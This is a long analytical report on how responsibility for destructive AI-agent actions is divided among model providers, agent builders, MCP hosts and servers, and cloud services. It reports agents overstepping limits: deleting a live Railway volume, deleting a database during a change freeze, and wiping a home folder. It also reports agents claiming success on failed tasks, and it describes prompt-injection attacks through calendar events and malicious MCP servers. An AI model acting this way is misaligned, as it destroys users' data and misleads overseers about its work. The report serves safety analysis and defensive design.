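CoSAI's five layers are the business that uses the AI system, the information it handles, the application, the platform that runs the model, and the model's provider. CoSAI gives the example of planted instructions that get past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and expose personal data. The model provider is responsible for how susceptible the model is to such attacks, and the platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate. The application's developer is responsible for the checks that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the company that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding what data it could reach.

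For destructive actions, the relevant duty is "implementing safety controls around tool execution". CoSAI gives primary responsibility for it to "agentic platform and framework providers", which supply the software that runs an agent's loop, and supporting responsibility to the application developer, which builds a product on that software. Both are agent builders as this report uses the term, so CoSAI largely agrees with people who want the check in the harness.

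CoSAI's framework is less clear when two companies share the work. Another of its tables makes the application developer accountable for "application safety systems" and gives the agentic provider only a supporting role. Cursor's maker plausibly holds both roles, so the division causes no trouble there. But if a bank built an agent on another company's framework and the agent deleted the wrong records, each company could cite the passage that favoured it.

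The rule of one accountable party also weakens as agents become more independent. CoSAI grades autonomy from L0, where a system only supplies information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or the user's organisation is accountable for what the agent does. At L2 and L3, where people approve plans or supervise the work, the application developer is accountable. At L4 and L5, where agents are most likely to act with nobody watching, the agentic provider and the developer have "shared accountability", which is hard to reconcile with having exactly one accountable party.

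The grading also creates an odd incentive, because a user who turns off approval prompts moves the agent up the scale and so shifts accountability from themselves towards the builder. A builder might reasonably object to taking on more of the blame because a customer switched off its safeguards, though one could reply that a builder that ships a setting like Cursor's Run Everything has chosen to offer it. CoSAI also keeps the user's organisation accountable for setting the boundaries within which the agent acts alone.

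CoSAI requires every autonomous agent to have a means of immediate human intervention. Its example table lists a limit of about ten seconds for halting an agent after a safety violation. By Crane's account, the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so an intervention that took the full ten would have come too late.

The larger problem is that no role in CoSAI's framework fits Railway. The framework's platform providers supply the infrastructure on which AI models run, but Railway was the outside service that received the agent's request. Applied to PocketOS in April, the framework would have given duties to Anthropic, Cursor's maker and PocketOS, but none to Railway, whose API change closed the gap.

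Agent 3SRM starts from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which divides 247 control objectives among cloud service providers, model providers, orchestrated service providers, application providers and AI customers. The Alliance acknowledges that it designed the matrix for ordinary AI services, and that agents make responsibility harder to trace, partly because they use tools across organisations. That describes the PocketOS case well. But the five roles belong to the supply chain of an AI system, and Railway supplied no part of Cursor.

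The Alliance addresses this difficulty by adding an Agent Owner, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions", including those of sub-agents. This keeps responsibility from getting lost in a chain of suppliers. If the Agent Owner is the company that deploys the agent, as the name suggests, PocketOS would have been accountable for the deletion, though its ability to prevent it depended on what Railway and Cursor's maker offered. The Alliance's summary of the model doesn't identify a control against destructive actions or the role that should operate it.

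Both frameworks came out after the April deletion, so neither could have influenced the parties. Both predict that they will work as the cloud model did, and that model has a record to examine.

### Public storage buckets

S3 stores files in containers called buckets. Under AWS's division of responsibility, customers decide who can read those files. AWS has always made new buckets private, so customers had to act to expose one, and some did so by mistake. A report quoted by TechBeacon lists incidents at Viacom, Verizon, Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton and Dow Jones.

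AWS first responded in 2017 by adding a label that showed customers which of their buckets were public. In 2018 it introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any permission that would open a bucket to the public. The setting was meant to prevent exposure through "a simple mistake or misunderstanding", according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*. AWS turned it on by default only for buckets that customers created in its web console, so buckets that scripts created through the API did not get it automatically. Google's deletion protection similarly depends on how the customer creates a database.

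AWS closed that gap in 2023. It announced the change on 13 December 2022, began to apply it on 5 April 2023 and had finished in every region by 28 April (AWS, 2023). New buckets now have the setting turned on, whether a person or a program creates them. Customers can still make a bucket public, but according to AWS's *Heads-Up* they must first remove the block with a separate request that needs its own permission.

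AWS therefore took more than four years after introducing the setting to apply it to every new bucket. During that time customers were responsible for permissions and had a warning label and a free tool, yet AWS still judged the default worth changing. AWS's page continues to make customers responsible for permissions, so the formal division of duty did not change. AWS's announcements don't include the number of buckets customers had exposed before or after the change, so readers can't tell from them how much the new default helped.

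### The Snowflake breaches

In April 2024 a criminal group began using stolen passwords to sign in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated. The group had obtained the passwords mainly through malware on computers that did not belong to Snowflake, and some dated from November 2020. The affected accounts lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity. Their owners had not replaced the stolen passwords or restricted where users could connect from.

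Snowflake and Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that they might have lost data. CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks* reported that the victims included Ticketmaster, Santander and Advance Auto Parts. *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty in 100M-Person Breach* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed data tied to at least 100 million people. *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign* (Coker, 2026) describes all 165 accounts as compromised, whereas Mandiant's original wording was "potentially exposed".

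Under the shared responsibility model, these were customers' failures. Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief* says that Snowflake, like most providers of finished software, secured the application and left configuration and access control to its customers. Mandiant found no evidence that Snowflake's systems were breached and, according to SecurityWeek, traced every incident it handled to a customer's compromised credentials. Snowflake's servers had accepted valid passwords, just as Railway's API accepted a valid token.

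However, customers did not have every tool they needed to do their part. Snowflake let individual users turn on MFA, but only later announced an option for administrators to require it of everyone in an account. Until then, a company that took its share of the duty seriously had to rely more on its staff to turn MFA on.

Snowflake then took over the duty itself. In June 2024 it told reporters that it was "developing a plan to require" MFA, as CyberScoop reported. Snowflake (2024) announced in September that it would enforce MFA by default for people in accounts created from October. Later that year Snowflake promised to block all sign-ins by password alone by November 2025. It missed that date. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out the revised schedule:

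| Scheduled period | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | People who sign in to Snowflake's web interface with a password must use MFA |
| May to July 2026 | New users must use MFA with a password everywhere, and customers can't create new password-based accounts for programs |
| August to October 2026 | Existing users must do the same, and programs can no longer sign in with passwords |

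The schedule ends two and a half years after the first attacks. Snowflake had already moved the last stage from August to October 2026 after customers complained that the milestones were too complex. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool that lets customers extend their deadlines, and trial accounts are exempt.

The delay is understandable, because programs can't answer an MFA prompt. Customers had to move every program that used a password to another method, such as a cryptographic key, or it would stop working. *Action Required*, a notice from the Snowflake partner Keboola, warns Keboola's customers that older connections will fail as the last stage takes effect from 7 September 2026. Railway's change to its API took only days, and its customers' scripts could keep running as before. The comparison suggests that providers take over a customer's duty faster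 when doing so breaks less.

Neither precedent fully matches an agent's mistake. The Snowflake losses came from thieves, and MFA would not stop an authorised agent from deleting a table. The S3 exposures are closer, since customers made the mistakes themselves with permissions they were entitled to use.

### Whether anyone could have been held to the duty

Defenders of the model can reply that customers failed at their part in these cases, and that without a written division nobody could have been held to any part. CoSAI (2026) makes this argument for agents. Without a division, it says, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model. With one, they can ask which layer's controls failed and who has to fix them, instead of whose fault it is.

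The Snowflake case partly supports this. By June 2024 investigators had identified three missing protections, and under the division of duties each was clearly the customer's to set up. PocketOS, Cursor's maker and Railway had no such agreed division in April 2026, and Crane and Cooper ended up blaming each other.

But Snowflake changed its sign-in rules even though it was not at fault under the division. AWS took on a task that its own division assigned to customers, and Railway acted within days although no framework required it to. Snowflake tied its first deadline to a separate public pledge, Secure by Design, run by the US government's cybersecurity agency, and missed that deadline by almost a year. A written division can identify whose control failed, but these providers improved their services for other reasons.

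CoSAI doesn't claim its framework is binding, and it leaves consequences, including legal liability, to regulation and contracts. It advises companies to write the division of duties into their agreements with suppliers. For the most autonomous agents, it recommends clauses that make the agentic provider accountable for the outcomes of the agent's decisions.

The defenders' strongest argument is about contracts, because a company can negotiate over a duty before an accident only if somebody has named it. A division of duties that covered recovery after an unwanted deletion would have shown Crane what Railway promised. If Railway promised nothing, he could have arranged his own backups or chosen another host. Such a division would help a large company more than a small one. CoSAI's plan for implementing its framework includes a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the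 five layers, and at a company the size of PocketOS one person might fill most of those roles.

The precedents also suggest that a provider can sensibly take over a duty when one default suits nearly all its customers, because it can then set that default without knowing anything about a particular customer. AWS believed that most applications didn't need public buckets, and hardly any company benefits from letting its staff sign in to a customer database with only a password. A recovery period for deleted data would also suit nearly all customers, though not those who need their data destroyed at once. No single default can determine which volume to delete, because the right choice changes with every request.

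## How the Model Context Protocol divides the duty between hosts and servers

CoSAI's framework has no role for the outside service that receives an agent's request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, has rules for both ends of the request. It is a technical specification, not a contract, but developers have to follow at least its message format for their programs to connect. The maintainers, who include engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI, released the current revision on 28 July 2026.

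### One tool call

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The *host* is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, so the agent builder writes it. A *server* is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's own computer or elsewhere. A *client* is a connector inside the host that links it to exactly one server. An agent that uses a file server and a database server therefore has one host with two clients.

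The sample call in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) looks up the weather in New York. The client first requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. The host passes this list to the model. When the model's output names the tool get_weather and the location "New York", the host decides whether to run the call or ask the user first. The client then sends the server the tool's name and the location. The server returns a line of text with the weather, and the host adds it to the model's next input.

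A request to delete a database would have the same form. It would include the tool's name and inputs, the protocol version, the features the client supports and usually the client's name. None of the standard fields holds the user's instructions or records whether anyone approved the call.

Two of the Model Context Protocol's design principles are that servers should be extremely easy to build, and that they should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The second principle protects privacy, since a weather server has no need to read the user's email. But it also means that a server can't judge whether a deletion fits what the user asked for.

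Some dangers arise only from a combination of tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, read text written by strangers and send messages out. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes how researchers created this combination with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. A calendar server can't detect whether the agent can also run code, but the host has the full list of tools.

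### Who must do what

In the specification, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason. For tool calls, the maintainers divide the main duties like this:

| | MUST | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate all inputs; implement proper access controls; limit the rate of calls; sanitise outputs | Notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes |
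| Host and its clients | Treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted, unless the server is trusted | Keep a person able to refuse calls; ask for confirmation of sensitive operations; show the inputs before sending them; log calls |

The server's binding duties mostly concern authorization. They would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent's token was valid. No rule on tools requires a server to delay a deletion, offer an undo or ask for confirmation first, though servers MAY ask.

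The host is responsible for obtaining the user's consent, but the wording of that duty is weaker than it looks. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the November 2025 revision, states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." But the "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such key words their formal meaning only when they appear in capitals. The draft of the July 2026 overview kept both passages. The tools page in the released July revision gives the formal rule, that there SHOULD always be a person who can deny a call.

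A host that runs tool calls without asking for approval therefore departs from a recommendation but breaks no formal requirement. The maintainers probably expect hosts to ask, but a strict reading of the specification allows both Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews calls in the user's place, and Cursor's Run Everything, where nothing reviews them.

The maintainers acknowledge that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A server receives the same message whether or not the host showed the user a confirmation dialog, so it cannot refuse requests from hosts that skip the dialog.

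The rules on credentials also leave gaps. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), servers that communicate over the web SHOULD follow the protocol's authorisation framework. Servers that run as a local program beside the host SHOULD NOT follow it, and instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning whatever the deployer has stored on that computer. An account-wide token stored there gives the local server access to the whole account.

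A server that checks scopes can list only the tools that the caller's token permits, so a model working with a read-only token would never see the deletion tool. The server can't distinguish between hosts this way, because each client reports its own name and nobody verifies it. The maintainers advise against relying on that name for security decisions.

### Annotations that a host can't trust

A server can attach *annotations* to each tool, which are short statements about how the tool behaves. The maintainers added them in March 2025. Four of them describe risk, and each has a default that applies when the server's author leaves it out:

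| Annotation | What it describes | Default | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| destructiveHint | Whether a change destroys something, as opposed to adding something | True | Show a warning if true |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
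| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | True | Check the output for planted instructions if true |

A host that follows the protocol's cautious defaults will treat a tool without annotations as one that modifies its environment, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external entities.

A server can annotate a tool as read-only and still use it to delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, raised this problem when the maintainers first reviewed annotations. He thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers,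 and letting each client decide how much weight to give the rest.

Annotations from an untrusted server are nearly useless to a host that honours the defaults, which is a fairly discouraging answer to Spahr-Summers's question. The defaults already describe the worst case, so an annotation can only add reassurance, such as that a tool is read-only or that it adds data without destroying any. A host can act on that reassurance only if it trusts the server. Untrusted annotations could still help a host that ignores the defaults, since it might at least show a warning when a server's author marks a tool as destructive.

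An accurate annotation can also fail to show that an action is irreversible. The destructive hint distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, and sending an email or a payment is additive. A mail server's developer could fairly mark its sending tool as non-destructive, and a host that prompted only for destructive tools would then send the email without asking. The hint also doesn't distinguish recoverable deletions from permanent ones. A tool that deleted Railway volumes would have had the same annotation before and after Railway added its 48-hour delay.

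Each tool's hints also stay the same for every call. One of the specification's sample tools, execute_sql, accepts any database query. Because some queries delete entire tables, its developer would have to mark the tool as destructive, and users would then see a warning even for queries that only read data. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, a group formed in April 2026 is considering annotations that change from call to call, as well as a draft proposal for checks before a call, though the group can only make recommendations.

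The maintainers now distinguish a *hint*, which informs a decision, from a *contract*, which enforces one. If a proposed annotation is useful only if it is true, they want it in the authorisation layer, the connection or the software that runs the tool. They write that someone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox, "not a boolean hint". By this test, a promise to keep deleted data for 48 hours is a contract, and only the company that stores the data can fulfil it.

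The March 2026 post also reported that hosts made little use of the annotations. Many servers provided none, and hosts varied in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults. Hosts most often used the annotations to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt, but none displayed them in the prompt or let users filter tools by them. Most hosts took installing a server as proof that the user trusted it, which defeats much of the purpose of treating the hints as untrusted.

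The closest thing to such a filter was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. Some of the other 83% presumably need their agents to change things, but the figure still suggests that only a minority of users will turn on an optional protective mode. The post attributes the uneven adoption partly to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than currently exist.

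### Confirmations that a server requests

A server can request a person's confirmation during a call, and the July 2026 revision changed how this works. Previously, the server sent the client a separate request while still handling the call, which required the connection to stay open. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the server now responds to the call with its question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

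Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a database, and the model calls a tool that deletes a table. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a confirmation would go like this:

1. The client sends the call with the table's name.
2. The server deletes nothing. It returns a result of the type "input_required", which contains a question for the user, such as whether to delete 40,000 customer records, and a string of characters called requestState.
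3. The host shows the question to the user, who accepts.
4. The client sends the same call again under a new identifier, with the user's answer and the unchanged string.
5. The server checks the string, deletes the table and returns a result of the type "complete".

This combines the server's ability to find out what the deletion would destroy with the host's ability to reach the person who asked for it. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database host Supabase, told the maintainers that the new method would let Supabase's tools confirm "a query that would delete data", according to the release post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. He said Supabase intended to support this. It also depends on hosts, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced on the same day that the company was still rolling out support for the revision across Claude products.

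The method also partly addresses whartung's objection that an agent would just reply "yes" to a confirmation request. The request goes to the host's code rather than directly to the model, so the model can't reply unless the host's developer lets it.

But the server still relies on the host, because it has no direct contact with the user and receives the answer only as a field in the client's second request. In the Ruby sample code in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a function in the client's program answers each question. That function could open a dialog box or return "accept" every time, and the server would receive the same message either way. The maintainers' description allows for this, since it says the client gathers the information "from the user or other sources".

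The protections around requestState don't close this gap, because a server can use them to confirm that an approval belongs to a particular call, but not that a person gave it. MainWP's confirmation token has the same limit. The requestState string passes through the client, so the maintainers require servers to treat it as something an attacker may have altered. If the string affects authorisation, the server has to protect it with a cryptographic check. The server should also tie it to the account, the original call and a short time limit. The client could still use an approval twice unless the server keeps a record of the approvals it has accepted.

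A server can at least require an answer before it acts. Each client declares which features it supports, and if a client doesn't support questions to the user, a server that needs to ask one has to return an error instead of proceeding. A cautious server would therefore refuse to delete a table when the host can't ask the user for confirmation, but it would still delete the table if the host declared support and then sent back an approval without asking.

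Servers can also supply their own interface, such as a form with buttons, but the host still displays it. Anything the user clicks goes through the same consent process as an ordinary call, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate post.

URL mode is a more independent option, in which the server's question contains a web address and the user answers there, outside the host. The client learns the outcome only by repeating its call. If the host fails to show the address, the server receives no approval and the data survives. This comes close to the text-message code that Crane wanted from Railway and has the same weakness, because an agent that controls a browser where the user is already signed in may be able to approve its own request.

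### The NSA's criticisms

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance for organisations that use the protocol. It concludes that the security of an MCP system depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Three of its criticisms of the protocol's November 2025 revision are particularly relevant to irreversible actions.

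Its first concern is that authorisation is optional. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those that include it often lack separate permissions for creating, reading, updating and deleting. Crane complained about the same gap in Railway's tokens. Mohiuddin's draft submission to the internet's standards body reports that some servers respond to tool calls without checking who sent them. Neither source gives counts, so they are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

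The NSA also criticises approval workflows, noting that some hosts can't record what a user has approved. Others ask for approval when the user first connects a server but not when its tools change, so a server that was harmless at installation can later gain access to sensitive data. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction when the user installed it and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The specification doesn't prevent this, because it only recommends a notice when the tool list changes and relies on the server itself to send it.

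The third criticism concerns *idempotency*, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect. Deleting a volume is idempotent, because there is nothing left for a second request to delete, but paying an invoice is not. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it.

The July revision arguably made this problem more pressing. Earlier versions could redeliver a response after a broken connection, but under the new one the client loses the response and must send the request again as a new one. An agent that paid an invoice and lost the confirmation could pay it twice, unless the payment tool requires something like an invoice number and refuses duplicates. The maintainers probably meant that any retry needs a new identifier, not that the client must retry every payment. A careful host would look up the payment before retrying, since the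 default annotation marks a tool as unsafe to repeat.

The maintainers' release post of 28 July does not mention the NSA, but the revision deals with some of the agency's concerns. The NSA had objected that MCP let servers send requests to clients, which reverses the usual pattern, and the revision ended this. Akamai, which sells security products, agrees that the change removes the risk of unsolicited prompts from servers, but says developers now have to build the critical security boundaries themselves. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* similarly describes a shift of responsibility from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

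The maintainers also tightened authorisation. Clients must now check which authorisation server issued a response and can't reuse credentials with a different server. These changes protect against stolen or misdirected credentials, but not against an agent that misuses valid ones.

One clarification might work against least privilege. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, a client that needs more permissions partway through a task should keep the ones it has already requested. This saves the user from approving the same permissions again, but an agent on a long task may end up with a broader token than any single step requires.

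### Servers that somebody else wrote

The protocol's division of duty is harder to apply when the server's author doesn't own the service behind it. Supabase writes a server for its own databases, so it can refuse a deletion in either the server or the database. But anyone can write a server that passes requests on to another company's API. The NSA's example of an attack on WhatsApp involved a third-party server that users had connected to their accounts. A separate, malicious server never contacted WhatsApp, but gave the host misleading tool descriptions that caused the agent to extract messages through the trusted server.

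In this arrangement, three parties stand between the model and the data: the host's developer, the server's author and the company that runs the service. The specification requires the server's author, who may be a volunteer, to validate inputs and control access. The author can add a confirmation but can't add a waiting period to the company's storage. If the author tells users that deleted files are recoverable, that statement depends on the company's policy, which can change without notice. The NSA points out that many popular servers are no longer maintained, including some that reach file systems and productivity services, so there may be nobody to correct the description.

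A company may not design the MCP server for its own service carefully either. The NSA reports that users of GitHub's MCP server granted it blanket access to act for them, so its tools could read and write in both public and private repositories. An attacker could exploit this to copy private material into a public repository without the user noticing.

A host can also bypass the server. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion request to Railway's API with curl, so no MCP server received the call or could have requested confirmation. An agent with a command line and a valid token can do the same with any service that has a public API, even if the service's own MCP server requests confirmation before every deletion.

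## What the end-to-end argument implies about who can stop the mistake

When an MCP server asks for confirmation before it deletes a table, the server can count the records at stake and the host can reach the person who gave the instruction, but neither can complete the check alone. Network engineers faced a similar problem around 1980, when they had to decide which part of a system should guarantee that data arrived undamaged. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gave an answer that became a central design principle of the internet. People can cite it to support putting the safeguard in either the harness or the service, depending on which they take to be the endpoint.

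### Careful file transfer

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example a program that moves a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk, the network carries it in packets, and computer B writes it to its own disk. A disk could return bad data, software on either computer could garble the file while copying it, the network could lose a packet, or a computer could crash halfway.

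Saltzer and colleagues recommend one check at the end rather than strengthening each step separately. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents that will almost certainly differ if the contents change. After the transfer, computer B reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two numbers match, the program marks the transfer complete. Otherwise it starts again.

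Even if the network's engineers guarantee that every packet arrives intact, the program still needs its own check, because a disk or copying error could corrupt the file outside the network. The guarantee only reduces the number of retries. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application standing at the end points".

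"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where computers called gateways passed data between several networks. The system verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old listings.

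Partial checks at lower levels are still worth having if they add little overhead. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts. Making the network somewhat more reliable would save the program many retries. Saltzer and colleagues treat this as a question of performance and advise against trying to make the lower level perfect. They also warn that a low-level function adds overhead for every application, including those that don't need it, and that the lower level may have too little information to do the job efficiently.

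The file transfer program can check afterwards because computer A still has the original. After an agent permanently deletes something, there is no original to send again, so a check at the end comes too late. Either the check has to come before the action, or somebody has to keep a copy. A soft delete does more than the partial checks that Saltzer and colleagues had in mind, because it keeps a copy and so lets the owner compare the result with what they wanted and start again.

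### Which side is the endpoint

The argument helps only after someone identifies the endpoints, and Saltzer and colleagues say this takes care. In a phone call, the network should skip damaged speech rather than delay the rest, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than avoiding delay. An agent that works while its user watches resembles the call, and one that runs overnight resembles the recording.

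People who want the check in the harness treat the user and the harness together as the endpoint. The purpose of the request is available there, while Railway, like the network, handles requests from many customers with different purposes. On this view, Railway's checks are useful but incomplete. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, gives this view some support. Claude Code claimed success on 82.1% of the tasks it failed, and Codex on 70.9%. In a further test, telling the agent when a grasp or placement had failed reduced false claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed tasks. Feedback on single actions wasn't enough to establish whether the agent had achieved the goal.

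People who want the check in the service treat the endpoint as the place where the action takes effect. A passage on acknowledgements by Saltzer and colleagues also supports this view. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, notified the sender whenever it delivered a message, but this was of little help to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving program had acted on the message. Only the receiving program could confirm that. Similarly, only Railway can establish what a deletion will destroy and whether anyone can restore it.

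The harness often lacks this information even when it has the exact command. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses how GPT-5.6 Sol wiped Matt Shumer's files. A subagent, a helper that the main agent had started, filled in the location of his home folder incorrectly and ran a deletion command on the folder itself. A rule could have required approval for that exact command, but the approval request would not have shown which files the command would delete.

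A service's reply can also mislead. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested agents on changes that had only partly succeeded, where the tool's response overstated the result. When the agents could verify the real state, the share of correct final reports rose by 52 percentage points across 27 pairs of runs, with a plausible range of 26 to 78. Verification made no difference for the GPT model tested, which already avoided unsupported claims.

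Neither the harness nor the service has enough information on its own to catch the deletion of a wrong volume. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove an old test volume, and the agent sends a request with the identifier of the live one. The harness has the user's instruction but can't tell from the identifier alone that the volume is live. The service can tell that the volume is live, but without the instruction it can't distinguish the mistake from a legitimate request, since customers do delete live volumes, for example when they close a product. In the PocketOS case, the agent had access to its instructions but, by its own unreliable account, never checked what the volume served.

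The harness can look up the volume before it sends the request. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) proposes such a design, in which fixed code checks each proposed action against the system's real state before the action runs. The service can also send a preview for the host to show the user, or the owner can compare the facts afterwards, during a waiting period. Each option needs something from both companies. A lookup, for example, works only if the service's API reports which environment a volume belongs to and whether deletion is final.

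*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on actions with outside effects, such as refunds. Failures often came from investigating too little or acting too early. Once an agent had established the necessary facts, it usually carried out the action reliably. Some combinations were good at judging a proposed action but much worse when they had to act themselves.

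### When the missing fact is in the deployer's files

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline simulations to test where things go wrong. Nearly every simulation had a matched control that lacked only the hazard originally reported as the cause. Of the 72 incidents in their catalogue that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common cause was an action on the wrong target.

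One simulation is based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's programming agent deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. In the simulation, the user asks the agent to repair a search feature. The project's README, its introductory file, mentions that the tests and the live site share a database. The tests recreate one of that database's tables, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. Current models did this in about half of the runs, while no records were lost in the 15 control runs.

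A check that compared the command with the user's request would probably have passed it, because careful programmers run the tests after a repair. The database's host would have received an ordinary command from a valid account. The deployer had written the missing fact where the agent could have read it, but the fact was in neither the instruction nor the request.

To find out why the agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful runs, stopped each at the first harmful step and had the same model choose again after a single edit. In 118 runs, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. Most often, the successful edit removed the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it (63 runs), or showed the agent the hazard (53 runs). One or both of these kinds of edit worked in 94 of the 118 runs. In another 42 runs, no edit helped, not even a warning in the last tool output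 before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of those.

The effect of a warning depended on its content. In simulations that each model had failed repeatedly, Wang and colleagues added a note after every tool output. When the note gave only the fact, harm still occurred in 58% to 82% of runs, depending on the model. When it also gave the consequence, such as that the tests drop the live database, harm fell to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of runs for the others. With a neutral note of the same length, harm occurred in 83% to 98% of runs. This suggests that a service's preview should describe what the customer will lose and not just name the volume. But Wang and colleagues already knew the hazard when they wrote the notes, and a service would have to find it.

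### Endpoints that nobody fully trusts

Saltzer and colleagues mostly assumed that the endpoints were reliable and wanted the same thing. Blumenthal and Clark, the latter a co-author of the original paper, argued in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (2001) that this was ceasing to be true. Users were by then exchanging data with strangers, some of them hostile, and had reason to doubt the software on their own computers. If nobody can trust the endpoints, engineers have a reason to enforce good behaviour in the middle of the network. Blumenthal and Clark also noted that a consumer who has to configure every device separately will probably get at least one wrong, which favours a common point of protection.

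Both points apply to agents, since a harness is a client that the service can't trust, and a deployer may have several harnesses to configure. Blumenthal and Clark worried that mechanisms in the core of the internet could make it less able to support unforeseen applications. A service that refuses unusual requests could likewise become less able to support unforeseen programs from its customers.

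Ten years later, Clark and Blumenthal's *The end-to-end argument and application design* returned to the file transfer example and added a person in St Louis who wants to move a file from San Francisco to Boston. She has each computer calculate the checksum and compares the results herself. The two computers are the ends of the transfer, but they only carry out her instructions. By the same reasoning, Cursor and Railway both act for the deployer, who is the real endpoint and is often absent when the request goes through.

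Clark and Blumenthal therefore replace "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", meaning that a function belongs wherever users can trust it to be done reliably, which may be at an intermediate point. Their example is a mail server that filters spam better than the recipient's own computer because it can compare messages sent to many people. Railway could similarly compare a deletion with its customers' usual deletions, or detect that a volume was in use a minute earlier. They also observe that "one actor's end is another actor's middle". In this dispute, Railway and Cursor's maker can each regard the other as the intermediary.

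Their woman in St Louis has to trust something, because a computer that corrupted the file but returned the right checksum would defeat her check. One of Wang and colleagues' simulations comes close to this. An agent copies files that are really iCloud placeholders, empty stand-ins for files stored online, and then deletes the originals. The placeholders pass the user's own check because their checksums are right. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 each lost the files in all three runs, although neither caused harm in nine other simulations of destructive actions.

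Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, explicitly apply the end-to-end argument to agents. They treat the agent as the endpoint and conclude that it can't fully prevent its own data leaks, because it would be enforcing rules on itself and an attacker can manipulate it. They propose a separate program beside each agent that checks every outgoing message against rules the agent can't change, then allows, redacts or refuses it, or refers it to the user.

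Tran and colleagues are right that a model shouldn't be the only guard on itself, but their argument is weaker against the harness, which can also run fixed code that the model's output doesn't alter. Their claim that their design "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere" is more plausible for leaks than for deletions. A program that inspects outgoing messages can detect private data in them, but a deletion takes effect inside the service, and the message requesting it may contain only an identifier.

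### The arithmetic of rare mistakes

Even a good check lets some mistakes through, and the number depends on how many calls the agents make. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents make 1,000 calls a day that change something, and that one in 10,000 of these is a mistake. That is one mistake every ten days on average. A check that catches 90% of them leaves one every 100 days, or about four a year.

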